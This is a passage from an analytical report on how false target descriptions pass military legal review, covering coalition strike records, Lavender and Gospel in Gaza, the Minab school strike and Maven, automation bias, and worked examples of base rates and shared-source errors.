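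Military staff called a report credible if they decided that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. They found just over 200 credible and about 1,100 not credible. Hathaway, Khan and their assistants read the credible reports and looked for patterns. Khan had visited the sites of many strikes for the New York Times. At 35 of them, she could find the exact place of impact and interview survivors or witnesses.

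The shares below come from the newspaper's analysis, as Hathaway and Khan report it. They overlap because a strike can involve more than one error.

| Error | In the military's records | At the sites the reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took civilians for fighters | 4% of credible cases | A major factor in 17% of incidents |
| Staff failed to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases and nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries |
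| Explosives at the target blew up | Nearly a third of acknowledged civilian casualties | Half of civilian deaths and injuries |
| A civilian came into view after the weapon's release | More than half of credible cases, but 10% of acknowledged casualties | No figure given |

Hathaway and Khan add that at least a quarter of the casualties came from strikes that raised questions about how staff judged proportionality beforehand.

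The first row, the most useful comparison for legal review, shows that misidentification was about four times as common at the visited sites as in the military's files. The visited sites were not a random sample, so the exact ratio means little, but the military's methods offer a good explanation for a gap in this direction. The military relied almost entirely on its own video to assess strikes. Across more than 1,300 files, its officials visited one site and interviewed witnesses in one other case. Video can show a pedestrian walking towards a falling bomb, but if a target folder wrongly calls a house a headquarters, officials reviewing the video will see what looks like a successful strike.

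A former senior official told Khan that people inside the military "would almost never know" that they had misidentified a target, because nobody went to look. Legal advisers cannot learn which kinds of description to distrust unless someone tells them which descriptions were false.

### Old, altered and disputed descriptions

Four strikes around Tabqa in Syria in March 2017 are the closest real parallel to the harbour building. The targets were two headquarters, a weapons factory and a police station. Officials had identified them long before but waited to strike until allied Syrian forces were entering the town. They approved the targets in a final review on 16 March, and aircraft struck them two days later.

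After complaints of civilian deaths, assessors reread the intelligence. The case for striking one headquarters rested on a single report, almost six months old, that an Islamic State security chief had frequented it. The file included a warning that there was no surveillance video of the target. It contained little evidence that only the Islamic State used the building, yet staff relied on that claim to take the building off the no-strike list. The supposed weapons factory had been a bakery and food distribution centre, and the intelligence on it was ten and twenty-eight months old. The police station had been a fire station. The assessors concluded that the strikes on the two headquarters had killed ten civilians. They rejected the claims about the other two buildings for lack of evidence, although there was no video of one of those strikes.

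A lawyer could have found these weaknesses in the existing files before the attack. If the lawyer had asked for the sources behind "exclusive use", they would have received one old report and a warning about missing video.

A target's description can also change shortly before a strike. In Mosul in early 2017, planners were about to attack a house where they believed fighters slept when they saw three children on the roof, so they sent the target back for more work. The next day the paperwork listed the children but described the house as a weapons factory, a target valuable enough to justify the higher expected harm without a more senior officer's approval. Reporters who later visited found that the strike had killed twelve civilians. They found no sign of an Islamic State target there, though fighters had been sleeping in a building across the street, which the strike did not touch.

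New intelligence may have changed the planners' minds, though the published account does not show whether it did. But when planners raise a target's value the day after someone notices children, an adviser should ask what new evidence led to the change, because the answer determines which facts the proportionality judgment rests on.

In another case someone objected openly. In March 2016, the coalition was considering an attack on a suspected chemical weapons facility in a residential part of West Mosul. Video showed ten children playing near it. Staff decided the children were only passing through and that a night attack would protect them. At the validation meeting, one participant disagreed because she knew the local customs about where children may play and believed these children lived in or beside the compound. The strike went ahead. The military later accepted that the strike had probably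 killed ten children, and the New York Times counted 21 dead civilians from one family.

Her objection also undermined the precaution of attacking at night, which helps children who play near a building and go home but increases the danger to children who sleep there. Validation includes the legal check, so she raised the doubt at the right time. The military's later assessment still concluded that the coalition had "fully complied" with the law of war and gone further than it required. Hathaway and Khan do not explain why her objection did not prevail at the meeting. The case shows that a good question raised at the right meeting can go unresolved if nobody has to answer it before the strike.

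Sometimes the reasoning made an objection almost impossible. Before a strike in Mosul in September 2015, staff decided that a villa was an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because up to seven men stood outside and some of them opened a gate for cars. Nobody saw weapons, but the later assessment explained that fighters often hid them, so their absence did not count against the identification. The strike hit two homes and killed four civilians.

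### Whether the errors are systemic

Hathaway and Khan argue that many of these deaths came from systemic faults that the military could have predicted and corrected. The same errors recurred over several years, and the military did little to learn from them. Slightly under 12 percent of the credible cases led to a full investigation, and about a quarter included any further review, recommendations or lessons. One strike near Raqqa hit what was probably a cotton gin because staff mistook white bags for explosive ingredients. The assessors saw no need for a full investigation because they expected it to reveal nothing new.

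The records show no disciplinary action and only one possible breach of the rules of engagement, which concerned the procedure for identifying a target. Hathaway does not think that prosecuting more individuals would help much, since it would leave the faulty systems in place. She would put more weight on a state's legal duty to correct practices that keep producing the same mistake. Her co-author Khan, as a journalist, did not take part in writing the proposals for reform.

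Hawija supports their view. The targeting staff could say that commanders had pressed them for a low estimate, and the commander could cite that estimate. The authors describe how everyone involved in such a strike can believe that someone else was responsible. A lawyer or a coalition partner can easily believe this too.

Repeated errors do not show how well a targeting system performs unless one also knows how often it was right. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told Congress that American and allied forces had attacked over 900 targets in the Kosovo campaign and caused unintended damage in 30 instances. He knew of only one, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which planners had the wrong location for a legitimate target. The air war against the Islamic State was much longer, and surveillance drones were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, so some mistakes would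 have happened under any procedure.

Hathaway and Khan's argument about learning is convincing, and it does not depend on a high error rate. A force that almost never visits the places it has bombed cannot know its error rate, and it will keep using old files like those at Tabqa because it gets no evidence that it should stop. Their evidence on how often errors happen is much less complete.

### The strikes that never happened

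Investigators start with a strike that went wrong. If a lawyer asks who uses a building, learns that it is a college and persuades the commander to cancel the attack, there is no civilian casualty report for Khan to request. The files therefore contain only cases in which every check failed, including the legal one.

Suppose two headquarters each carried out ten mistaken strikes in a year. Legal advisers at the first also stopped ninety attacks on wrongly described targets, while those at the second stopped none. Investigators who examined only the twenty strikes could find old reports and unasked questions at both places and easily conclude that the lawyers were equally useless. Voss sees a similar bias in the legal literature, which rarely discusses intelligence analysis except after unexpected civilian deaths.

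The files also leave out errors that nobody reported and those where the military did not believe the reports. In April 2015 an airstrike on an electricity substation in Mosul killed 18 civilians. The military dismissed the report of these deaths as not credible and changed its mind only after Khan published her findings. The newspaper's count of civilian casualties at the sites it visited was nearly double the coalition's.

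The embassy strike was an unusually easy error to discover because the occupants' government complained, and the Pentagon knew within hours. If the officer had mistakenly located the target at an insurance office instead, the military might have recorded a successful strike on the directorate's headquarters, and the error would not have appeared on Hamre's list of 30.

The public files leave out cancelled strikes, which makes lawyers look worse than they are, and undiscovered errors, which makes the whole process look better than it is. The files don't show which effect is larger. An armed force could find out more by keeping a record of why each target was rejected and by checking who was actually in the building for a random sample of approved targets, whether or not anyone had complained.

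## Machine-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

Software can add targets to a list much faster than a headquarters can find people to check them. Israeli intelligence officers have said that programs marked people and buildings for attack in Gaza. In Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System to prepare strikes for the first day of a war, and one of those strikes hit a school. Most of the public evidence about errors in both wars comes from insiders who spoke anonymously.

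### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

*'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, described two Israeli programs. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham in interviews that Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marked people. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

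According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

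Lavender could mark someone who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The phone mistake resembled the one at the harbour building, because the phone, like the building's coordinates, had stayed the same while its user changed. A 20-second check of the person's sex would not reveal that change. The 90 percent figure does not apply to Gospel, whose mistakes would concern buildings.

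The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published. It denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

The officers and the military disagree about how carefully anyone checked the facts, but both say that checking them was the job of intelligence staff. Neither describes a legal adviser asking why the program had marked a particular person. When a lawyer heard that an analyst had confirmed a target, that could have meant a proper examination or a 20-second glance, and the lawyer could have found out by asking what the analyst had looked at.

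### The strike on Minab

Much more is public about a single American error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The school was next door to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. On 11 March, Turse wrote in *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a US military "targeting error" had led to the killings.

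The fullest account of that error is a Bloomberg investigation from September, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings to the reporters anonymously. CNN published an earlier account in July, based on three anonymous sources. The Pentagon has not confirmed either account.

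Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 180. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The counts differ partly because they include different groups. In March Just Security counted at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents, but other early reports gave 165 as the number of schoolgirls alone. The counts were also hard to check independently. Amnesty International UK could not speak directly to witnesses or bereaved families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet on the day of the strike.

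Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. Officials cited by Bloomberg said two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds. Just Security reported that three missiles hit the compound, the third probably close to the second. Both accounts could be right if the third fell outside the school grounds, but nobody has published a full list of impacts.

After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, a Turkish newspaper article, reported a forty-minute gap between two strikes. If the gap was that long, someone might have had time to look at the damage before the next missile. Just Security leaves open whether targeting officers knew the result of the first strike, or whether the later ones followed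 a program that nobody reassessed.

### How the building changed

The school building once belonged to the naval base, so the American record was probably correct to describe it as military when an analyst wrote the entry. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. According to Just Security, workers had also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

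Later images show the change more clearly. One from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's report, adds that images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard. The school also had a website, and public mapping data reflected its new use.

This makes Minab an easier case than the harbour building, where a new photograph might not resolve the question. At Minab, an adviser who asked for the newest picture and checked with an analyst what had changed since the entry was written would probably have learned about the playground. Anyone in the room could then have seen that the description needed rechecking.

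Even if the record had been corrected, a strike on the base next door would still have needed legal review, because the base was a lawful target. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which carried out the attack, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC missile base, according to Yeniçağ. Even if he was right about the base, the school's location would not make it a lawful target. With the right facts, planners would have removed the school from the list and considered how close to children the weapons aimed at the base would fall. They might also have chosen an hour when the school was empty.

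Iran also had a duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes that putting a school so close to a military compound appears to be a clear breach of that duty. He also discusses the attacker's duty to verify targets, which Iran's breach would not remove. Iran's choice of site explains why children were in danger when US forces attacked the base, but not why those forces had listed the school itself as a target.

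### The analyst's note

Bloomberg reported in June that at least one American analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a computer system. That system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the targeting process, and nobody corrected the site's entry in the main database.

CNN's sources gave a similar account. In *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, a summary of CNN's report, Aydogan (2026) attributes the discovery to a separate surveillance tool and says the finding never reached decision-makers. The two versions may describe the same note, with one emphasizing the analyst and the other the software the analyst used.

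Something very similar had happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A 1997 report gave the right address for the Yugoslav directorate, but nobody copied it into the databases. In both cases someone in the American government had information that could have prevented the strike. The published accounts of Minab do not explain why the analyst's remarks were not added to the main entry. The analyst may have lacked permission to edit it, or may have assumed that someone else would.

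A lawyer's questions were least likely to help at this step. An adviser who asked for the evidence behind the entry would have received what was in the main database, which did not include the note. To find it, the adviser would have had to ask whether any other system held remarks about the site, and an officer would have had to know where to search. But the note recorded changes that were visible on satellite images, so a fresh look at those images would have led to the same conclusion without the note.

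### Warnings that the records were old

According to CNN's sources, the targeting system carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were years old and that staff needed to check them again. Straight Arrow News identifies the databases behind those records as the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and MARS, a newer platform that will eventually replace it. Antena 3 writes that a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before anyone could add it to the strike list.

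Senior commanders gave that approval for some targets without waiting for a new check. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If those two are right, the school's record presumably had a warning. Nobody has published the record, and the reports do not include the warning's wording or the name of the officer who approved the target.

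As the war approached, the staff were trying to update old records on thousands of targets, starting with those most likely to be hit first. These were mostly mobile targets and sites that seemed to pose the greatest threat to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. The staff had largely finished that group when the bombing began, but the information on many fixed sites was still more than ten years old.

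That order of work makes sense for protecting American forces, since missile launchers move and can fire back. It works less well for protecting civilians, because a building can change its use without moving. Strikes on fixed targets are also easier to postpone, since a naval building will still be there three days later, after someone has looked at a new image. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a building full of naval officers might have contributed to that response. But this was a reason not to wait only if the officers were there, which no one had checked.

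An adviser could have asked whether the record had a warning and who had approved the target despite it. Answering would have taken no analysis, and would have turned a routine approval into an explicit choice to attack on information that the military's own system had marked as unreliable. The answer would not have revealed that the building was a school. A warning that an entry is old is much weaker than a warning that children are present, and the commanders who bypassed it probably believed, perhaps correctly, that most old entries were still accurate.

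### Maven and the timetable

The school site was still classified as an IRGC facility when it went into Maven with other possible targets. Maven, made by the American company Palantir Technologies, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff with tasks from targeting to commanding operations. According to the Los Angeles Times, people involved in the inquiry said the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

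In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each fits the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. But the program or officer making this assessment starts from the target's description. An IRGC naval building fitted the operation's aims very well, and making the assessment faster did not test whether the building was an IRGC naval building.

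The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information and inconsistencies, though it is not clear why. A legal adviser could have asked whether the software checked the age of its data or only displayed the data. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, so someone there may have been able to answer. If Maven did not check, the staff would have known that they still had to do so themselves.

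US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to settle on targets. The strike rate does not show how fast staff reviewed the targets, because they can review planned targets before a war starts. Nobody has said how long the review of the school site took.

Boothby, by contrast, argues that planners had every incentive and opportunity to choose the first day's targets with the greatest care, because a long military build-up preceded the war. This is persuasive for a fixed building. Even if the final choices took place in a few hurried days, the building's entry had been wrong for about ten years, and an analyst had noticed signs of the error seven years before the strike. The legal duty to take precautions certainly applies once staff start preparing an attack, though it is unsettled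 whether it also covers the upkeep of records in peacetime. The hurry was also partly the government's choice, since the United States, unlike a commander under fire, could have started later or with a shorter list.

### The dispute over the software's part

Just Security wrote in March that investigators were examining whether human analysis, an AI-assisted targeting tool or both had caused the mistake, and that officials thought the tool was an unlikely cause. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, hurried planning and staff cuts.

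These accounts are compatible. On the public evidence, the main database listed a school as a naval building long before the war, and Maven did not introduce that mistake. The later complaint is about people, who seem to have trusted Maven to catch errors it was not checking for. Researchers call this general tendency automation bias. Maven may therefore have made people less likely to check for errors, even if it misidentified nothing itself.

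A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users of such tools often form ideas about them that differ from the contract. Palantir's denial is a fair answer to the charge that Maven produced the error, but it does not address why some users believed the program would warn them, or whether anyone had told them otherwise.

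After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but its success is hard to judge without knowing how many it missed. The function suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, though not that Palantir had a duty to supply one then. If the function reads only the main database, it could detect that an entry is old but would miss a note in an unconnected system.

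Former officials gave a third version in November, reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They said that the systems had mostly done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He was speaking about the war in general, but if he is right, Central Command staff were relying on the systems to reject targets when their main use was to generate them.

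The officials in the Bloomberg account said some staff relied on Maven too much, but they did not say how many, or whether they included the people who handled the school's record. Blaming overreliance is also convenient for senior officers, since it shifts attention to junior staff and a contractor and away from the commanders who reportedly decided to bypass the warnings.

### The missing civilian-harm check

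Another office might have looked at the school without a lawyer asking. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed who might be present at a target and developed less dangerous ways to attack. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once did this work, including about 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

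Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of it. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the staff of several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed this on the cuts and on a decision to leave the civilian-harm team out of planning and operations. The review was not compulsory, but it had become routine in recent years. A legal adviser could therefore have wrongly assumed that it had taken place, though asking would have revealed that it had not.

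The officials were unsure whether the team would have raised doubts about the site. Its methods suited the problem, because mapping the civilian surroundings of a base in a town includes looking for schools, and this one had a website and a painted playground. The cuts therefore removed a reasonable chance of catching the error. But even the old team of ten would have faced more than 100 targets per person on the first day alone. It would have had to choose which to examine, and might have skipped an old entry that everyone accepted as military.

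### Whether a lawyer could have found the error

Bloomberg reports that the Minab site went through the usual assessment process, which has "traditionally" involved lawyers, along with analysts, imagery specialists and commanders. Doctrine calls for a legal review of targets, so one probably took place, but almost nothing about it is public, and none of the officials quoted so far has described it.

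Orenstein (2026) argues in Just Security that such a review could not have exposed the mistake. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as part of the naval base and supplied that classification to Central Command. A lawyer who started from it would have had no reason to object. Orenstein concludes that the failure was systemic rather than individual.

Orenstein's claim is right about a review that rests on the old classification, but almost by definition, since nobody can discover that a premise is false by reasoning from it. Much of his own article suggests that the lawyer did not have to accept the premise. He gives operational lawyers a share of the responsibility for verifying targets, and he writes that American doctrine requires current data and does not let targeting officers simply accept a label inherited from a database. He also stresses that the correct information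 was easy to find. If all that is right, a lawyer who carried out even a small part of that duty to verify could have started the search that led to the school.

Orenstein wrote in March, before the reports about the note and the warnings. The warnings weaken his argument because the age of the data was probably on record inside the targeting system, where a lawyer could have learned it without any skill in intelligence. But they also offer him some support, because if senior commanders had already seen a warning and approved the target anyway, they might have treated a lawyer's question about dates the same way.

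The most likely result is somewhere between the two. Asking for the newest evidence of who used the building would quickly have shown that the entry was about ten years old. It would have revealed the school only if someone had then ordered a new look at the site, and a commander in a hurry could have refused. The lawyer could have made refusing harder by advising that the military had not yet done everything feasible to verify the target, as the law requires. The commander would then have had to override legal advice as well as a message in a database.

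The number of targets is a better defence of the lawyers than the state of the classification, because a few advisers could not have investigated 1,000 targets one by one. But if the system had already marked the doubtful records, they could have asked for a list of fixed targets with unresolved warnings and checked those first. Orenstein's contrast between systemic and individual failure also seems too sharp. A process that lets every reviewer accept the previous reviewer's label is a faulty system, but any of those reviewers could still have questioned the label.

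He suggests that prosecutors could charge dereliction of duty, a military offence that does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. They would need to identify a person who had a duty to check or correct the data. A legal adviser would be hard to prosecute, because the public American manuals contain no clear instruction to question the age of intelligence. Someone whose job was to keep the entry current would be a more obvious defendant.

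Several facts would help to settle how far the lawyers could have intervened, and none of them is public:

- whether a lawyer examined the school site as a separate target or approved it as one line in a long list
- what the lawyer saw on the screen, including any picture, date or warning
- whether the officer who approved the target despite its age consulted a lawyer about doing so
- whether the legal opinion was conditional on the building still being in military use.

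Boothby listed questions for the inquiry about which sources planners considered, which they left out, whether the information raised doubts, and whether those doubts reached the people deciding on the attack. The list doesn't mention legal advisers, although Boothby was one himself. He said the list was incomplete, but the omission suggests that even a military lawyer readily leaves the facts about a target to planners and commanders.

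### The UN finding and the American response

In September the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and described this failure as more than negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding covered the Minab strike and another the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The report is not binding, but courts could eventually use its evidence.

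Orenstein had reached a milder conclusion in March, that a mistake based on old entries fell well short of a war crime because nobody involved seemed to have known that the building was a working school. He added that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the classification was wrong. CNN reported warnings that the data were old, which is not quite the same as a warning that the classification was wrong. But a commander who hears that a ten-year-old record needs checking, and attacks without checking it, has knowingly taken a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to carelessness. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is disputed, and the American military generally takes the narrower view that it is not.

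The US government has mostly avoided discussing verification. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the UN report. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly as saying that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Other officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians, which addresses the charge of deliberate attack but not the mission's complaint that nobody had checked properly.

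President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. In June he said that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, and in July he told Fox News he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it still had to investigate how to prevent them.

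The Pentagon's investigators seem to know a good deal. A CNN source said officials understood within days how the mistake had happened. The full investigation began in March, and by September officials were saying it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. It had not published the report by 2 December 2026.

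Members of Congress are trying to force the release of the Pentagon's final report on the Iran school strike. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it, but would not by itself make the report public. The Senate's draft has similar language. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. If they interviewed the legal adviser, the Pentagon may already know what that lawyer saw and asked.

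## Calculations and experiments on how errors pass review

Even a full public account of the Minab strike would explain only one error. Calculations can show how a false target description gets past an entire staff of competent people, and researchers can test how people respond to deliberately wrong advice.

A false description can survive legal review in at least four ways:

- The reviewer treats the identification as given and checks only the law.
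- Somebody turns a probability into a plain label, such as "command post".
- Several checks rely on the same faulty data, which makes the mistake a shared-source error.
- There are so many targets that nobody has time to examine each one.

The calculations below use invented numbers, except where they name a source, because real error rates are not public.

### Checking the law and accepting the facts

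Suppose analysts nominate 1,000 targets and get 100 of the descriptions wrong. Each wrong description still names something a force may lawfully attack, such as a headquarters or a weapons store, because the analysts would not otherwise have nominated it. A lawyer who checks only the law will pass all 100 without making a legal mistake. Adding a second lawyer, or a better one, would not catch these errors, because applying the law to a description does not test whether the description is true.

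The same review might still stop 30 attacks on correctly described targets because they would kill too many civilians. But a commander who sees the lawyer reject 30 targets may conclude that the process is strict about everything, when it caught none of the 100 wrong descriptions.

Experiments on legal judgement in war have mostly studied how people apply the law, rather than how they assess intelligence. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule, using dilemmas about how many civilians a force may kill as a side effect of attacking a legitimate military target. Their participants included 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre where one of the researchers works. They also tested laypeople.

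The researchers judged reliability by whether experts agreed with each other, responded to the factors that should matter, and resisted bias. *Unreliable Protection* reports that experts and officers responded well to the relevant factors, while laypeople did not. But the experts disagreed widely about how many deaths were acceptable. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

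These participants knew the subject, so the results are probably some evidence about legal advisers, although an academic answering a survey has no commander waiting for an answer. The survey did not test whether experts would question a target's identity, because its dilemmas assumed that the target was legitimate.

The skill the experts showed can also make their judgements worse when the intelligence is wrong. A proportionality judgement should take the target's importance into account, so a good expert will accept more civilian deaths for a command post than for a minor storehouse. If the "command post" is really a block of flats, the expert will have accepted those extra deaths for no military gain.

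### How a probability becomes a label

An identification often depends on several separate judgements. For example, an analyst might think it 80 percent likely that a certain phone belongs to an enemy commander. If it does, there is an 80 percent chance that the phone was in a particular house last night. If it was, there is an 80 percent chance that the commander runs operations from the house and was not there to visit his brother. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Each judgement sounds solid on its own, and the person who labels the house a "command post" may have seen only the last one.

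Leaving out the probability also distorts the proportionality judgement. Suppose analysts think a building is 70 percent likely to be a command post. They expect an attack to kill 5 civilians if they are right and 30 if it is an ordinary apartment building. A lawyer who reads "command post, 5 civilians expected" weighs five deaths against a definite military gain. Including the uncertainty raises the expected toll to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30, or 12.5 deaths, and adds a 30 percent chance of no military gain. The law does not require this calculation, and many lawyers would dislike it, but a lawyer who never sees the 70 percent figure cannot take it into account in any other way either.

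When software labels someone a fighter, the probability that the label is correct can be much lower than the program's accuracy suggests. For example, a program might scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 percent are fighters, and catch 90 percent of the fighters but wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 other people, so a flagged person would have about a 48 percent chance of being a fighter.

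| Group | People scanned | Share flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 1% | 9,900 |

The program has classified almost 99 percent of the million people correctly, and a salesman could truthfully say so. Yet only 9,000 of the 18,900 people on its list are fighters, or about 48 percent. As a formula, the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is

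(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of fighters in the population. Non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so a small error rate among non-fighters produces more names than a high success rate among fighters.

If the same program scanned a million people of whom 10 percent were fighters, it would flag 90,000 fighters and 9,000 others, and about 91 percent of its list would be right. An adviser therefore cannot use a test on one population to judge how far to trust a list drawn from another. The adviser needs to know what share of the people flagged in the population being scanned turned out to be fighters. The 90 percent that officers reported for Lavender was this kind of share, whereas the 90 percent in the example is the share of fighters that the program catches.

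Somebody also has to set the score at which the program flags a person, and commanders who want more targets can lower it. Suppose this raises the catch rate from 90 to 95 percent and the rate of false flags from 1 to 2 percent. The list then gains 500 fighters and 9,900 other people. Only about a third of the people on it are now fighters, but the file that reaches the lawyer might look exactly the same as before.

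Language models could make the uncertainty even harder to see. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that these models can present false information confidently, and that a smooth interface can keep users from seeing where the data came from. They argue from how the tools work and do not measure how often users are misled. The danger for a lawyer is that a sentence like "the building serves as a command post" reads the same whether the evidence for it is strong or almost nonexistent.

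### Several checks with one source

A factual check can catch errors that a purely legal review misses, but how many it catches depends on where the reviewer gets the facts. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 nominations with 100 wrong descriptions, a check against the original database catches 10 of the errors and a check against a separate source catches 60.

| Type of review | Wrong descriptions caught | Wrong descriptions left |
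|---|---|---|
| Law only | 0 | 100 |
| Facts, using the same database | 10 | 90 |
| Facts, using a separate source | 60 | 40 |

The database check catches a few errors because some entries contradict themselves, such as a "naval headquarters" far from any water, but it cannot catch a wrong entry whose details are consistent with each other.

Repeating a weak check helps less than one would expect. If three checks each caught 10 percent of 100 errors and their failures were unrelated, about 73 errors would remain. If all three checks use the same database, they may catch the same ten errors each time and leave 90. The three signatures on the target folder would still probably make it more convincing to the next person who reads it.

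The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a second program, as accurate as the first, checks the 18,900 people on the list from the earlier example. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's, it will confirm 8,100 fighters and only 99 other people, so about 99 percent of the remaining names will be right. If it uses the same phone records and makes the same mistakes, it will confirm all 18,900 names, more than half of them wrongly. Agreement between two programs is therefore worthless as evidence if they make the same mistakes, and nobody can tell whether they do without knowing what data each one used. Most real pairs of programs presumably share some mistakes but not all.

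The circular check of the coordinates in Belgrade was a shared-source error that involved no artificial intelligence. Woodcock and Dorsey think software makes such errors more dangerous by quickly turning old data into large numbers of usable targets. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who said in a documentary about the Minab strike that records went for years without review. He said internal rules required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. This is one person's account, but if it is right, any number of checks against those records could have passed the same old mistakes.

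A check with a separate source will also raise doubts about some good targets. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 900 correct descriptions, staff would have to re-examine 45 good targets along with the 60 bad ones. More than half of the doubts would be justified, so the extra work seems worthwhile when a strike can wait a few days.

### Too many targets

Reviewing 1,000 nominations at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or about three and a half days for four lawyers working twelve-hour shifts. In ten minutes, a lawyer can read a short brief and ask who uses the building, but may not get an answer.

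In an illustration from *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year by traditional methods, while an AI system might generate 50 in a day. If a lawyer spent ten minutes reviewing each target, the traditional targets would take about 17 hours a year and the AI system's would take more than eight hours a day.

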